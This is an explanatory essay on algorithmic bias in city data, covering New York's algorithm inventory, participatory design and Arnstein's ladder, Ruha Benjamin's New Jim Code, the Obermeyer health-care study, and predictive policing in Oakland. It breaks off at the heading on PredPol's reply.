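# Algorithmic bias against communities in city data: the arguments of Ruha Benjamin and Sasha Costanza-Chock, and participatory design as a response

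## How city records become algorithmic decisions, and what participatory design means

City governments keep records of almost everything they handle, including street complaints, arrests, inspections, benefit claims and school applications. Many now use software to estimate from those records where the next problem will arise or whose case officials should look at first. Researchers speak of algorithmic bias when the mistakes or side effects of such a system regularly harm some groups more than others. The bias can hurt individuals or a whole community, meaning people who share a place or a social position and whom a system affects together. People often disagree about who belongs to a community and who may speak for it.

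Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton University, argues that new technology can reproduce old racial inequality while looking more neutral than what it replaces. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher and designer, argues that marginalised communities should lead the design of whatever affects them. Costanza-Chock builds on an older tradition called participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help make decisions about it rather than only answer questions.

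### From record to action

Child protection in New York shows each step from a record to an official act. The city's Administration for Children's Services conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit has enough staff to review about 3,000 of them a second time. Since 2018, a statistical model has helped the unit choose which cases to review. These details come from the city's official inventory, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

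The process starts when someone phones the state's child abuse register to report a worry. The agency opens a case, and staff record what they find and whether the child spends time in foster care. The agency gathered about a million such observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. Its analysts then chose a label, which is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. Here the label is a substantiated allegation (one that officials investigated and upheld) of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The analysts fitted the model to 80 percent of the old cases, looking for patterns in a family's earlier contact with the agency that tended to precede such a finding, and tested it on the other 20 percent.

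On the tenth day of a new investigation, the model scores every child in the case, and the case gets the score of the child at highest risk. The unit reviews the highest-ranked cases. If reviewers find gaps in the paperwork or in the investigators' practice, they raise them with the field office. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the agency says it does not use them to make decisions about services for families.

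Local inequities can enter this process at several points, starting with which families are recorded. A family has no file until somebody calls, so two households with the same troubles can have very different files if more officials observe one of them. Inequities can also enter through the label, because a substantiated allegation is a finding about abuse, not a direct measure of it. Unreported harm counts as no harm, and if one field office upholds allegations on thinner evidence than another, the children in its area will look more endangered. The agency retrained this model in 2025 partly because changes in its own policies and practices had shifted the data.

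A related problem is that most of the inputs are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else, as past investigations here stand in for danger. New York's Fire Department also uses proxies when it scores about 330,000 buildings to schedule inspections. It estimates the chance of a fire partly from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency complaint line, and the chance of injury or death partly from felony crimes nearby. These may well be useful predictors, but they also depend on who calls the city and which crimes the police learn about.

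Finally, the harm from a wrong score depends on how officials use it. The same child welfare agency ranks families by how likely they are to apply to a homeless shelter, and uses the ranking to help decide which families get 100 housing vouchers. The Department of Correction flags newly admitted people at high risk of returning to jail so that two discharge planners can offer them extra help. In both cases, a wrongly high score gives people help they did not need. If a judge used the jail's flag to decide on bail, the same error could keep someone in jail.

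None of this proves that the child welfare model is biased. The inventory entry has no breakdown by race or neighbourhood, so an outsider can't tell whether it is. A fair test would also need to compare the model with other ways of choosing cases, since the unit would still have to pick 3,000 without a ranking.

### Two districts and their potholes

In an invented example of the recording problem, two districts have 100 potholes each. Residents report 60 of them in District A and 20 in District B, perhaps because people in B have less spare time, speak another language, or have stopped expecting the city to respond. The city assigns repair crews in proportion to reports, so District A, with 60 of the 80 reports, gets 75 percent of the crews and District B gets 25 percent.

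Suppose the crews can fill 80 potholes. They fill 60 in A and 20 in B, which leaves 40 in A and 80 in B. An even split, which would match the equal need, would have left 60 in each. The disparity comes from under-reporting, which means that real incidents are missing from the records, or reach them late, at rates that differ between places. It arises even though the arithmetic is correct and no official meant any harm. If the crews also log other potholes they notice while at work, next year's records will over-represent A even more, a feedback loop like the one critics of predictive policing describe.

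An obvious remedy is to delete race and income from the data. In this example there is nothing to delete. Write *n* for the true number of potholes in a district and *r* for the fraction that residents report. District A's share of the crews is then

*n*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub>),

and since the two districts have equally many potholes, this comes down to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. Neither race nor income appears in the formula. But if either of them influences how often people report, it influences where the crews go.

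A more sophisticated system has the same problem. Say the city trains a model to predict next month's reports from the postcode, the age of the housing and the number of past reports. Removing a race column leaves the postcode, which in a segregated city is a good proxy for race, and removing the postcode as well still leaves the past reports. Even if engineers could remove every proxy, the model would still be predicting reports rather than potholes. Testing on held-out data won't reveal this, because those data are reports too, and a model that predicts them perfectly will still split the crews 75 to 25. Deleting data can even make things worse, since an analyst without income data can't compare reporting in rich and poor districts.

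The city needs to estimate *r* for each district. If it knew the rates were 60 and 20 percent, it could divide each district's reports by that district's rate and get 100 potholes in both. But it can't work out the rates from the reports alone, because twenty reports could mean that residents reported a fifth of 100 potholes or all of 20. It needs other evidence, such as an inspector's count on a sample of streets.

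Following the reports still has some advantages. They are cheap and quick, and they show that somebody minds. A hole on a busy road may attract more complaints because more cars hit it, in which case some of the gap between A and B reflects a real difference in nuisance, though the reports don't show how much.

### Harm to a person and harm to a place

In the example, the crews filled every pothole that anyone reported, so no resident of District B can complain of a refused request. An auditor who checked the requests one at a time would find nothing wrong, and would see the harm only by comparing the districts.

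The New York Police Department uses facial recognition to search arrest and parole photographs for possible matches to an image from an investigation. A false match harms a particular person, who can in principle learn of the error and contest it. When a city ranks places, there may be no such person and no decision letter to appeal. Fairness measures that compare error rates between groups of people can also miss the problem if nobody has grouped people by where they live.

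Agencies record this distinction on New York's inventory form, where they must state whether each tool affects individuals, property, organisations or "geographic space". For ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects possible gunfire, the police list only geographic space, and they note that locations with problematic alerts may need more officers or investigations. The Tenant Harassment Risk Model falls between individuals and geographic space. It scores residential buildings from 0 to 100 based on violations, 311 complaints, the building's finances and eviction filings, and outreach workers use the scores to choose where to knock on doors. If the tenants of a badly run building rarely complain, its score may be too low for anyone there to get a visit.

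### What cities now run

New York is one of a few cities that publish a list of their algorithms. Its 2025 list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 55 tools in 2024 and 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) still gave these as the latest figures in November 2026. Local Law 35 requires agencies to report a tool if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services.

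The tools vary widely. Some rank or score, like the ones above. Others interpret images and sound: one uses road cameras to detect flooding, and another helps staff decide whether to issue a summons for a loud muffler. A matching algorithm assigns children to schools. Agencies also use large language models to draft social media posts, simplify emergency advice and translate, and the 311 app now tries to match a resident's photograph to the right kind of service request. Outside New York, Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* describes two cities that use cameras and AI to find nuisances such as abandoned cars and code violations. Cameras could find the potholes that nobody reports in District B, but they could also lead to enforcement against residents whose overgrown yards had bothered none of their neighbours.

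The total of 86 counts the child welfare ranking and a single use of Google's Gemini to make an app icon as one tool each. The housing department developed the tenant harassment model but reported no tools, because the model appears under the agency that uses it. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reports that critics call the list imperfect. Agencies also classify each tool by autonomy, and the child welfare, fire and tenant scores all count as "informative", meaning that staff may disregard them. But a ranking that staff may disregard still has a large influence on which 3,000 of 50,000 files they open.

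### Participatory design

In *Participatory Design*, Kuhn and Winograd trace the field to Norway in the early 1970s, when computer professionals worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to give workers more influence over the systems entering their workplaces. The best known of these professionals was Kristen Nygaard, co-developer of SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language. At its 1970 annual meeting, the union decided to start the project, which ran from January 1971 to 1973 (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, *User Participation*, 1994).

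The project began conventionally, with researchers investigating and local unions at four workplaces serving as reference groups. Pelle Ehn, who took part in the later projects, writes in his history *Scandinavian Design* that the union members could not apply the findings to their daily work. So groups of workers began choosing problems from their own workplaces and meeting at least twice a week, with the researchers assisting them. The best-known result was a set of "data agreements", a local one in 1974 and a national one in 1975. The agreements required management to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems, in language a non-specialist could understand, before putting its decisions into effect, and to give them access to the documentation.

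A Swedish project called DEMOS, which ran from 1975 to 1979, found that workers can be represented in a design project and still have little influence over it. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, the state railway wanted to install a planning system that broke repairs into timed steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Each of management's project groups had at least one union representative. Ehn calls their chances of influencing the design more or less illusory, since the basic question of how the shop would plan its work never came up. The union then set up its own investigation, with the DEMOS researchers as advisers, and demanded a halt until it had an agreement. Management officially accepted this demand. Repair workers then drafted an alternative in which everyone could do every task and the teams planned their own work. The union also asked management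 to count the cost of an independent union investigation as part of the investment in any new system.

A Swedish act of 1977 helped somewhat by requiring employers to negotiate before major changes, but if the talks failed, the employer still made the decision.

The UTOPIA project (1981–84) moved from bargaining over technology to designing it. Researchers and graphic workers set out to specify software for laying out newspaper pages. Diagrams of information flows didn't help the workers, but mock-ups, some made of just paper and boxes, let them show their craft by doing it. The software vendor ran short of capital and never finished a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig object that the project backed one skilled trade at the expense of others in the same workplace. They find it hard to see that the case for the women who typed in the journalists' copy had any effect on the project's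 work agreements. The same objection can arise wherever one group speaks for a whole community.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite a 1977 list of three reasons for participation: it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it gives users realistic expectations and lowers their resistance, and it gives people a say in decisions about their work. A manager can want the first two without giving up any decisions. When that happens, according to Bødker's *Creating Conditions for Participation* (1996), the chosen users often can't call a meeting with their colleagues during working hours, and management makes the final decisions. Others then treat what the chosen users say as the view of "the users", though their colleagues never backed them.

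### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) already offered a scale for telling such cases apart. Drawing on her experience as an adviser to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, she defined participation as a redistribution of power and sorted it into eight rungs.

| Rung | What residents get | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|
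| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme's policy and management | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats with real powers, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Some seats and the right to advise, while officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Surveys, meetings and hearings | Tokenism |
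| 3. Informing | News from officials, with no channel for reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to correct the residents themselves | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Places on a rubber-stamp committee | Non-participation |

Arnstein's examples show how the lower rungs fail. In Providence, Rhode Island, officials proposed four small playgrounds for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the black part, though half the residents were black and half were white. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot, and the meeting approved the plan. In surveys, poor mothers kept saying that they most wanted playgrounds, but most of them didn't know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein suspected that they would have answered differently if they had known free health insurance was an option.

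Consultation sometimes works. Because local stores overcharged residents, planners in Denver assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents pointed out that the stores also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein thought partnership required an organised community that resident leaders answered to, pay for those leaders, and money for residents to hire and fire their own experts. In Philadelphia, a residents' council won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for staff. No plan could go to the city council until the residents' council had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after residents made angry demands. None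 reached full citizen control, because city councils kept final approval.

Arnstein acknowledged that neither residents nor officials are a single bloc, and that a ladder describing the real world might need 150 rungs. She also listed the arguments against community control: it encourages separatism, fragments public services, costs more, lets opportunists within the group take over, and can leave residents running a programme without enough money. She took these arguments seriously, but answered that the advocates of control had seen every other approach fail.

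The ladder still works as a rough gauge. In the summer of 2025, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation discussed its inventory with the public at four library sessions in Queens, each with 10 to 30 people. It then changed the form, so agencies now report how autonomous each tool is and how often they use it. This was consultation, and it affected what agencies report about their tools but not decisions about whether to use them.

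## Ruha Benjamin's argument: how neutral-looking technology reproduces racial inequality

The bias in the pothole example required neither a prejudiced official nor data on race. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Benjamin makes a similar but much broader argument about hiring software, medical scores, policing and more. She adds that such systems are hard to challenge because people assume they are neutral, and she calls them the New Jim Code. The name adapts the title of *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment, which alludes to the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. According to the definition Hopkins quotes in a review also titled *Race After Technology*, a technology belongs to the New Jim Code if it reproduces existing inequities while people promote it and see it as more objective or progressive than older forms of discrimination. A "whites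 only" sign does not meet the second part of this definition because it discriminates openly.

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American institutions have long treated black people worse than white people in housing, policing, medicine and work, and their records reflect this.
2. Designers train systems on those records and decide what the systems should predict. Leaving out race doesn't keep the old pattern out of the results.
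3. People trust the results more than they would trust an openly prejudiced official, so they question them less, and nobody in particular answers for the harm.
4. Designers and buyers could look into this history and choose differently. If they don't, they help keep the inequality going, whatever they meant to do.

Benjamin concludes that new technology will tend to reproduce racial inequality, and sometimes deepen it, while looking like an improvement. Better software helps, but it won't be enough if the institutions around it stay the same.

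### Four forms of the New Jim Code

The book has a chapter on each of four forms. Benjamin calls the first engineered inequity, meaning designs that rank people and so amplify existing hierarchies. Her opening example is Beauty AI, a 2016 contest advertised as the first international beauty contest judged by artificial intelligence. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies, without make-up, glasses or beards. The judging software had learned from images that people had labelled, and it scored features such as wrinkles and facial symmetry. Of the 44 winners, 38 were white, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin, as Benjamin recounts in *Engineered Inequity* (2019). The result dismayed the organisers. Benjamin is most concerned that they also hoped to assess people's health from their photographs, because a system that links light skin to beauty, and beauty to health,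 will mark darker people as unhealthy.

Default discrimination happens when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In 2013 Allison Bland, a media specialist, was driving through Brooklyn when Google Maps told her to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The software had read the X in Malcolm X's name as a Roman numeral. In *Default Discrimination* (2019), Benjamin points out that engineers had worked hard to get computers to read Roman numerals, so by their own standard the software had worked. She treats such glitches as evidence of which problems the designers thought worth solving. Bland tweeted that she now knew there were no black engineers at the company, a remark also quoted in *Discriminatory data*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*. One mispronounced street name can't establish that, and Benjamin says elsewhere that a black programmer might well write biased software.

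In the same chapter, Benjamin discusses a questionnaire for predicting whether prospective parolees will reoffend. The questions cover their education, jobs, finances and neighbourhood. She argues that discrimination has shaped all of these, so the score partly measures how much racism a person has experienced, even though none of the questions are about race. She makes a related argument about PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur.

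Coded exposure concerns which people a device detects and on whose terms. Benjamin's *Coded Exposure* (2019) opens with a webcam user who suspects that "my Blackness is interfering" with the computer's ability to follow him. Long before webcams, colour film distorted darker skin because the film industry had calibrated it on white subjects alone. Benjamin's best-known example is a hotel soap dispenser that shines near-infrared light and releases soap when enough of it bounces back from a hand. Skin with more melanin absorbs more of the light, so the dispenser can fail to detect it. This explains the failure, but not why the maker chose this sensor or why nobody noticed the problem in testing. Benjamin also points out that people whom a dispenser fails to detect may face far too much scrutiny through police facial recognition.

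The last form, technological benevolence, covers products sold as remedies. In a talk that Data & Society published as *Race After Technology*, Benjamin discussed Promise, a company that offers an alternative to jail before trial by tracking people through an app and GPS. The rapper Jay-Z had invested in it. Benjamin called it dangerous because it looks like social betterment while making it easier to lock people up again. Supporters of electronic monitoring answer that it lets people live and work outside prison. That is a reasonable defence when the alternative is a cell, but a court might otherwise have released some of these people without conditions, and for them the tracker is an extra burden. Whether Promise does more harm than good depends on how many people are in each group, and Benjamin gave no figures on this in the talk.

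### Why intent is not needed

The linguist John McWhorter argued in *Time* that machines can't be racist because they have neither brains nor intentions. Google's photo software had labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas, but he wrote that nobody at Google had deliberately programmed it to do so. In reply, Benjamin describes an insurance adjuster who bears no malice and simply enters a customer's credit score into a formula. Government housing and economic policies once deliberately concentrated wealth among white people. Credit scores can reflect the effects of those policies, so the adjuster can pass those effects on in the price of insurance just by doing her job.

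In an interview with Koenig for *The New Jim Code* (2019), Benjamin said that if somebody is breaking into your car, you don't ask whether he feels in his heart that he is a thief. This is only partly right, because intent matters a lot for blame but much less for whether somebody should repair the harm. Courts ask about intent before they convict anyone of theft, and a driver who takes an identical car by mistake hasn't committed theft. But the owner still has a right to get the car back.

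Benjamin said in the Data & Society talk that she dismissed intention altogether in early drafts of the book, until the sociologist Tamara Nopper objected that nobody can design anything without intending something. Benjamin now asks which intentions went into a design, and says that a wish to maximise profit can have discriminatory effects without any racial hatred.

### The health-care algorithm

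The best-measured example appeared in *Science* a few months after Benjamin's book. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that helps American hospitals pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely inspect them, but the researchers had the inputs, scores and later medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

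The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. Patients in the top 3 percent of predicted costs qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor for consideration. Using cost as a proxy for need was reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more to treat and the programme existed partly to save money.

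The researchers compared black and white patients who had the same score. Write *R* for the score, *C* for the next year's costs and *H* for the number of active chronic conditions. If the score treats the two groups alike as a prediction of cost, then average costs at each score should match:

*E*[*C* | *R*, black] = *E*[*C* | *R*, white].

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

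Both results can be true because black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Software that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill black patients were. An auditor who tested only its cost predictions would have passed it.

The team then trained three new models the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3 percent of patients each one picked.

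| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the chosen group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending.

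The larger increase given in the paper's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real model must predict, so 46.5 percent is a benchmark that none of the retrained models reached.

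When the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build the label into a later version of the product, but this was only a test and doesn't show how many more patients received care. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, telling it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. Obermeyer and several colleagues later published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) to help health organisations look for similar mismatches between label and need.

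*Science* printed Benjamin's commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), alongside the study. She imagines that the software had existed in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a black mother of five, came to Johns Hopkins Hospital in pain. Hospitals spent less on black patients, so the tool underestimates her need without anyone having to mention her race. The hospital sends her home, and her cancer advances until it kills her. The real Lacks also died, after treatment in a segregated ward.

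Benjamin also objected to the researchers' language. They wrote that "something about the interactions" between black patients and the health system reduces the care those patients use. She replied that black patients don't cost less so much as "they are valued less". The study establishes the gap in spending more firmly than its causes. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible causes, including transport, childcare, distrust and doctors' views of black patients. They also cite a trial in which black patients randomly assigned to black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. This suggests that the encounter with the doctor matters, but it doesn't show how much of the $1,801 gap the encounter explains.

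### Do algorithms or people discriminate more?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein make the main opposing case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They compare the algorithm with its usual alternative, a human decision-maker. An employer who turns down a black applicant may lie about the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different name on the form. With an algorithm, an investigator can inspect the label, the inputs and the training data, change one of them and see how the result changes. They add that this works only if the law makes organisations keep those records and open them to scrutiny.

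Mullainathan has studied discrimination by both people and algorithms. In 2004 he and Marianne Bertrand published a study for which they had sent employers thousands of invented résumés. In *Race after technology* (2019), Benjamin cites their findings that applicants with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks, an advantage worth about eight extra years of experience, and that the gap persisted among employers whose adverts promised equal opportunity. The experiment showed that employers discriminated, but it couldn't correct their bias. Mullainathan also co-authored the health-care study, in which the team found the source of the algorithm's bias and removed most of it in a test by changing the label.

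Some evidence also suggests that software could do better than the people it assists. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and others used New York City bail records to simulate replacing judges' decisions with a model's predictions. They estimated that the city could jail up to 42 percent fewer defendants with no rise in crime, and also reduce racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant missed court dates. The study was a simulation, though, and it took the recorded outcomes as given.

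In *Engineered Inequity*, Benjamin cites numerous studies showing that welfare caseworkers discriminate against racial minorities, and claims only that automated decisions aren't magically fairer. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, but her side still has good replies to Kleinberg and his colleagues. Although algorithms can be scrutinized in principle, this is uncommon because companies keep most of this software secret, as Obermeyer and colleagues also complain. A single faulty system can also harm more people than one prejudiced official. In her talk, Benjamin described a Michigan system that flagged up to 40,000 people for unemployment fraud and was wrong in 93 percent of cases.

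The health-care team could expose the faulty label only because they had blood tests and diagnoses as a second measure of need. Cities often have no such second measure for unreported crime or child abuse, so, as with the potholes, opening up the algorithm may not expose the bias in its label.

Whether staff or software discriminates more will vary from case to case. To find out for a particular office, researchers need to compare the two on the same decisions, as Amsterdam did when it measured the bias of both its welfare caseworkers and its model. The health-care study includes a partial comparison. Of the patients who entered the programme, largely through their doctors' decisions, 19.2 percent were black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent. The doctors did little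 to correct the software, but they could see its output, so this isn't a test of what they would have done alone.

### Could the New Jim Code be shown wrong?

Another complaint is that Benjamin's concept explains too much, because if every possible result fits the theory, no result can count against it. The concept covers a soap dispenser, a beauty contest, a map and a parole score. Coded exposure includes both cameras that fail to detect black people and cameras that follow them everywhere. Software that ignores race may count as default discrimination, while software that tries to correct for race may count as technological benevolence.

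Benjamin said in the talk that some readers told her the book was "all over the place" and wanted a neat table of types. She preferred to draw connections between technologies because she wanted concepts that people could apply in many settings. In *Engineered Inequity*, she grants that not every prediction has racist effects, and says that grand promises about technology should put us on alert.

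The best way to defend the idea of the New Jim Code is to use it to generate hypotheses and test them one system at a time. Applied to the hospital software, it leads to the claim that black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score, which could easily have been false but held up. The "Malcolm Ten" error is much weaker evidence. Benjamin calls it a form of "digital gentrification", but she measures no harm from it, and a rule that misreads every X would produce the same mistake without telling us much about race. She also says that predictive policing software will "always" be more likely to send officers to black neighbourhoods like the one she grew up in. No single case could support a claim that broad, but researchers can at least check it city by city.

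Other claims are moral, and data can inform them but not decide them. Benjamin writes that a prediction that matches the current crime rate is still unjust, because selective policing helped produce that rate. How much policing distorts the figures is an empirical question. But even if researchers could correct for all of the distortion and some difference between neighbourhoods remained, the city would still have to consider whether sending more patrols to one of them was fair, and what else it could do with the money.

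The same mixture of fact and value appears in the dispute over risk scores in criminal justice. Benjamin cites ProPublica's finding that a score in Broward County, Florida, wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Such a gap can arise even when a flag means the same thing for both groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, where 50 will reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. A tool flags 60 people in A and 20 in B, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend. Yet the tool has wrongly flagged 24 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend (48 percent), and only 8 of the 80 in B (10 percent). As Obermeyer and colleagues note, a system can't in general satisfy every such definition of fairness at once. Analysts can calculate the errors each choice produces, but somebody still has to decide which error matters more,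 and Benjamin objects that companies and agencies now decide this without asking the people they score.

### Abolitionist tools and the limits of design

The subtitle of Benjamin's book includes the phrase "abolitionist tools". She takes the word "abolitionist" from the movement to abolish prisons, which wants to move money from policing and prisons into education, jobs and mental health care. The tools she has in mind include many things besides software, such as political education, art, and ways for communities to look after their own members.

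Appolition, an app proposed by the developer Kortney Ziegler, turns people's spare change into bail money. By the time of the Data & Society talk, it had raised more than $137,000, and local organisations had used the money to free at least 40 people. Critics asked whether this just gave more money to the courts. Ziegler answered that courts return bail when a case ends, so the same money can free somebody else. Like Promise, Appolition deals with people stuck in jail before trial. Benjamin approves of Appolition because it supports groups that were already doing this work and leaves nobody wearing a tracker.

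Sometimes the right response to a proposed system is to refuse it. In St Paul, Minnesota, the police, the public schools and other agencies agreed to share data on young people, intending to build software that would predict which of them were "at risk". More than 20 local organisations formed a coalition against the plan in 2017, and the city eventually dissolved the agreement in favour of what it called a more community-led approach. A coalition in another city could copy this campaign more easily than it could retrain a model. But stopping a system doesn't settle how the city should find and help the children who do need support.

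Benjamin also likes satire such as the White Collar Early Warning System, a parody of crime prediction. It maps where financial crime is likely and warns users when they enter a high-risk area, usually one with many banks. Its makers built a profile of the typical offender from LinkedIn photographs of 7,000 corporate executives, and the average face is white and male. The parody makes it easy to see that somebody decided which crimes the real systems should look for.

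Benjamin is wary of design itself. Hopkins's review quotes her asking whether, instead of "liberatory designs", people might demand "just plain old liberation". She worries that designers will answer a problem with a product, and that other ways of organising life will be overlooked. This sets her somewhat apart from Costanza-Chock, whose remedy centres on design. Still, she said in the talk that rewriting the health-care algorithm was perfectly fine, so long as nobody supposed that it would also fix insurance or medical training. The figures support both points, since changing the label can put more sick patients on the list next year but does not reduce the $1,801 gap in spending.

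Her later books focus less on software. According to Princeton University's *In her new book, Ruha Benjamin finds hope* (2022), *Viral Justice* (2022), which she conceived during the first months of the pandemic, uses the virus as a model of how something tiny can spread, and argues that small changes in how people live can spread justice too. *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) returns to technology, with a focus on whose imaginations "get to materialize as our shared future", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, *Imagination*. Benjamin warns there against the near-utopias that technology's leaders offer, in which the well-off escape problems instead of solving them and everyone else lives under surveillance.

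## Predictive policing in Oakland and other American cities

Researchers have used simulations, a large cache of real predictions and a randomised trial to study whether predictive policing affects black neighbourhoods most, as Benjamin says it "always" will. Their results are mixed.

Predictive policing uses statistics to decide in advance which places or people the police should pay attention to. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think tank overview from R Street Institute, the term caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then police chief of Los Angeles, worked with federal officials on forecasting crime. Some systems score people. In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) describe how a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400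 people on the department's "heat list". Other systems score places, and most of the research on bias is about those.

### From earthquakes to patrol boxes

The best-known system for scoring places was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. It divided a city into boxes 500 feet on each side, estimated the risk of crime in each box for the coming shift, and marked the riskiest on a map. Officers visited these boxes between calls, ideally for "about 6 minutes per hour", as Jabri reports in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). Visible patrols are supposed to deter crime, so the method can succeed without any arrests.

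The model comes from earthquake science. An earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and burglars likewise tend to return to places they know. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting, because each event raises the chance of more. PredPol published a version of its formula for the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t*:

*λ*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = *μ*<sub>n</sub> + Σ *θω* e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

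Here *μ*<sub>n</sub> is the box's long-run background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes already on record in that box, at times *t*<sub>i</sub>. Each crime initially adds *θω* to the rate, and this addition fades faster when *ω* is larger. The parameter *θ* is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off.

In an invented example, one box has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day and the next has 0.06, with *θ* = 0.3 and *ω* = 0.1 per day. A burglary in the first box raises its rate by 0.03, to 0.08, so it outranks its neighbour for about 11 days. Such temporary increases are why the boxes moved around so much. In the large jurisdiction that Jabri studied, nearly half of the boxes that made the list over about nine months were on it for fewer than six day shifts.

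PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. They described the inputs accurately, but both parts of the formula depend on which crimes the police have recorded. As with the pothole data, any resulting bias can't be removed by deleting a race column, because the data has none.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac, who worked with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), chose to study drug offences. There is usually no second measure of crime, but a national health survey collects people's reports of their own drug use.

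They started with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, an artificial set of residents that matches the real city's demographic make-up. They combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each small square of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even, varying mostly with population density. The police records for 2010, however, clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

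Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. The resulting patrols would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. They would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

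In this first experiment, patrols had no effect on the records. In the second, the researchers added 20 percent to the crimes observed in every targeted square, to simulate officers noticing offences they would otherwise have missed, and included the extra crimes in the data for the following days. Each day, the predicted rate in the targeted squares moved further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the experiment shows that this algorithm can create a feedback loop, but not how strong the loop would be in a real police department.

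The map of drug use is also an estimate. It applies national survey answers to one city and places drug use where users live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and that roughly 65 percent of the incidents in the police data were for possession rather than dealing. This answer is only partial because nightclubs aren't spread around a city the way homes are, but clubs and parties seem unlikely to account for a 200-fold gap.

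### PredPol's reply

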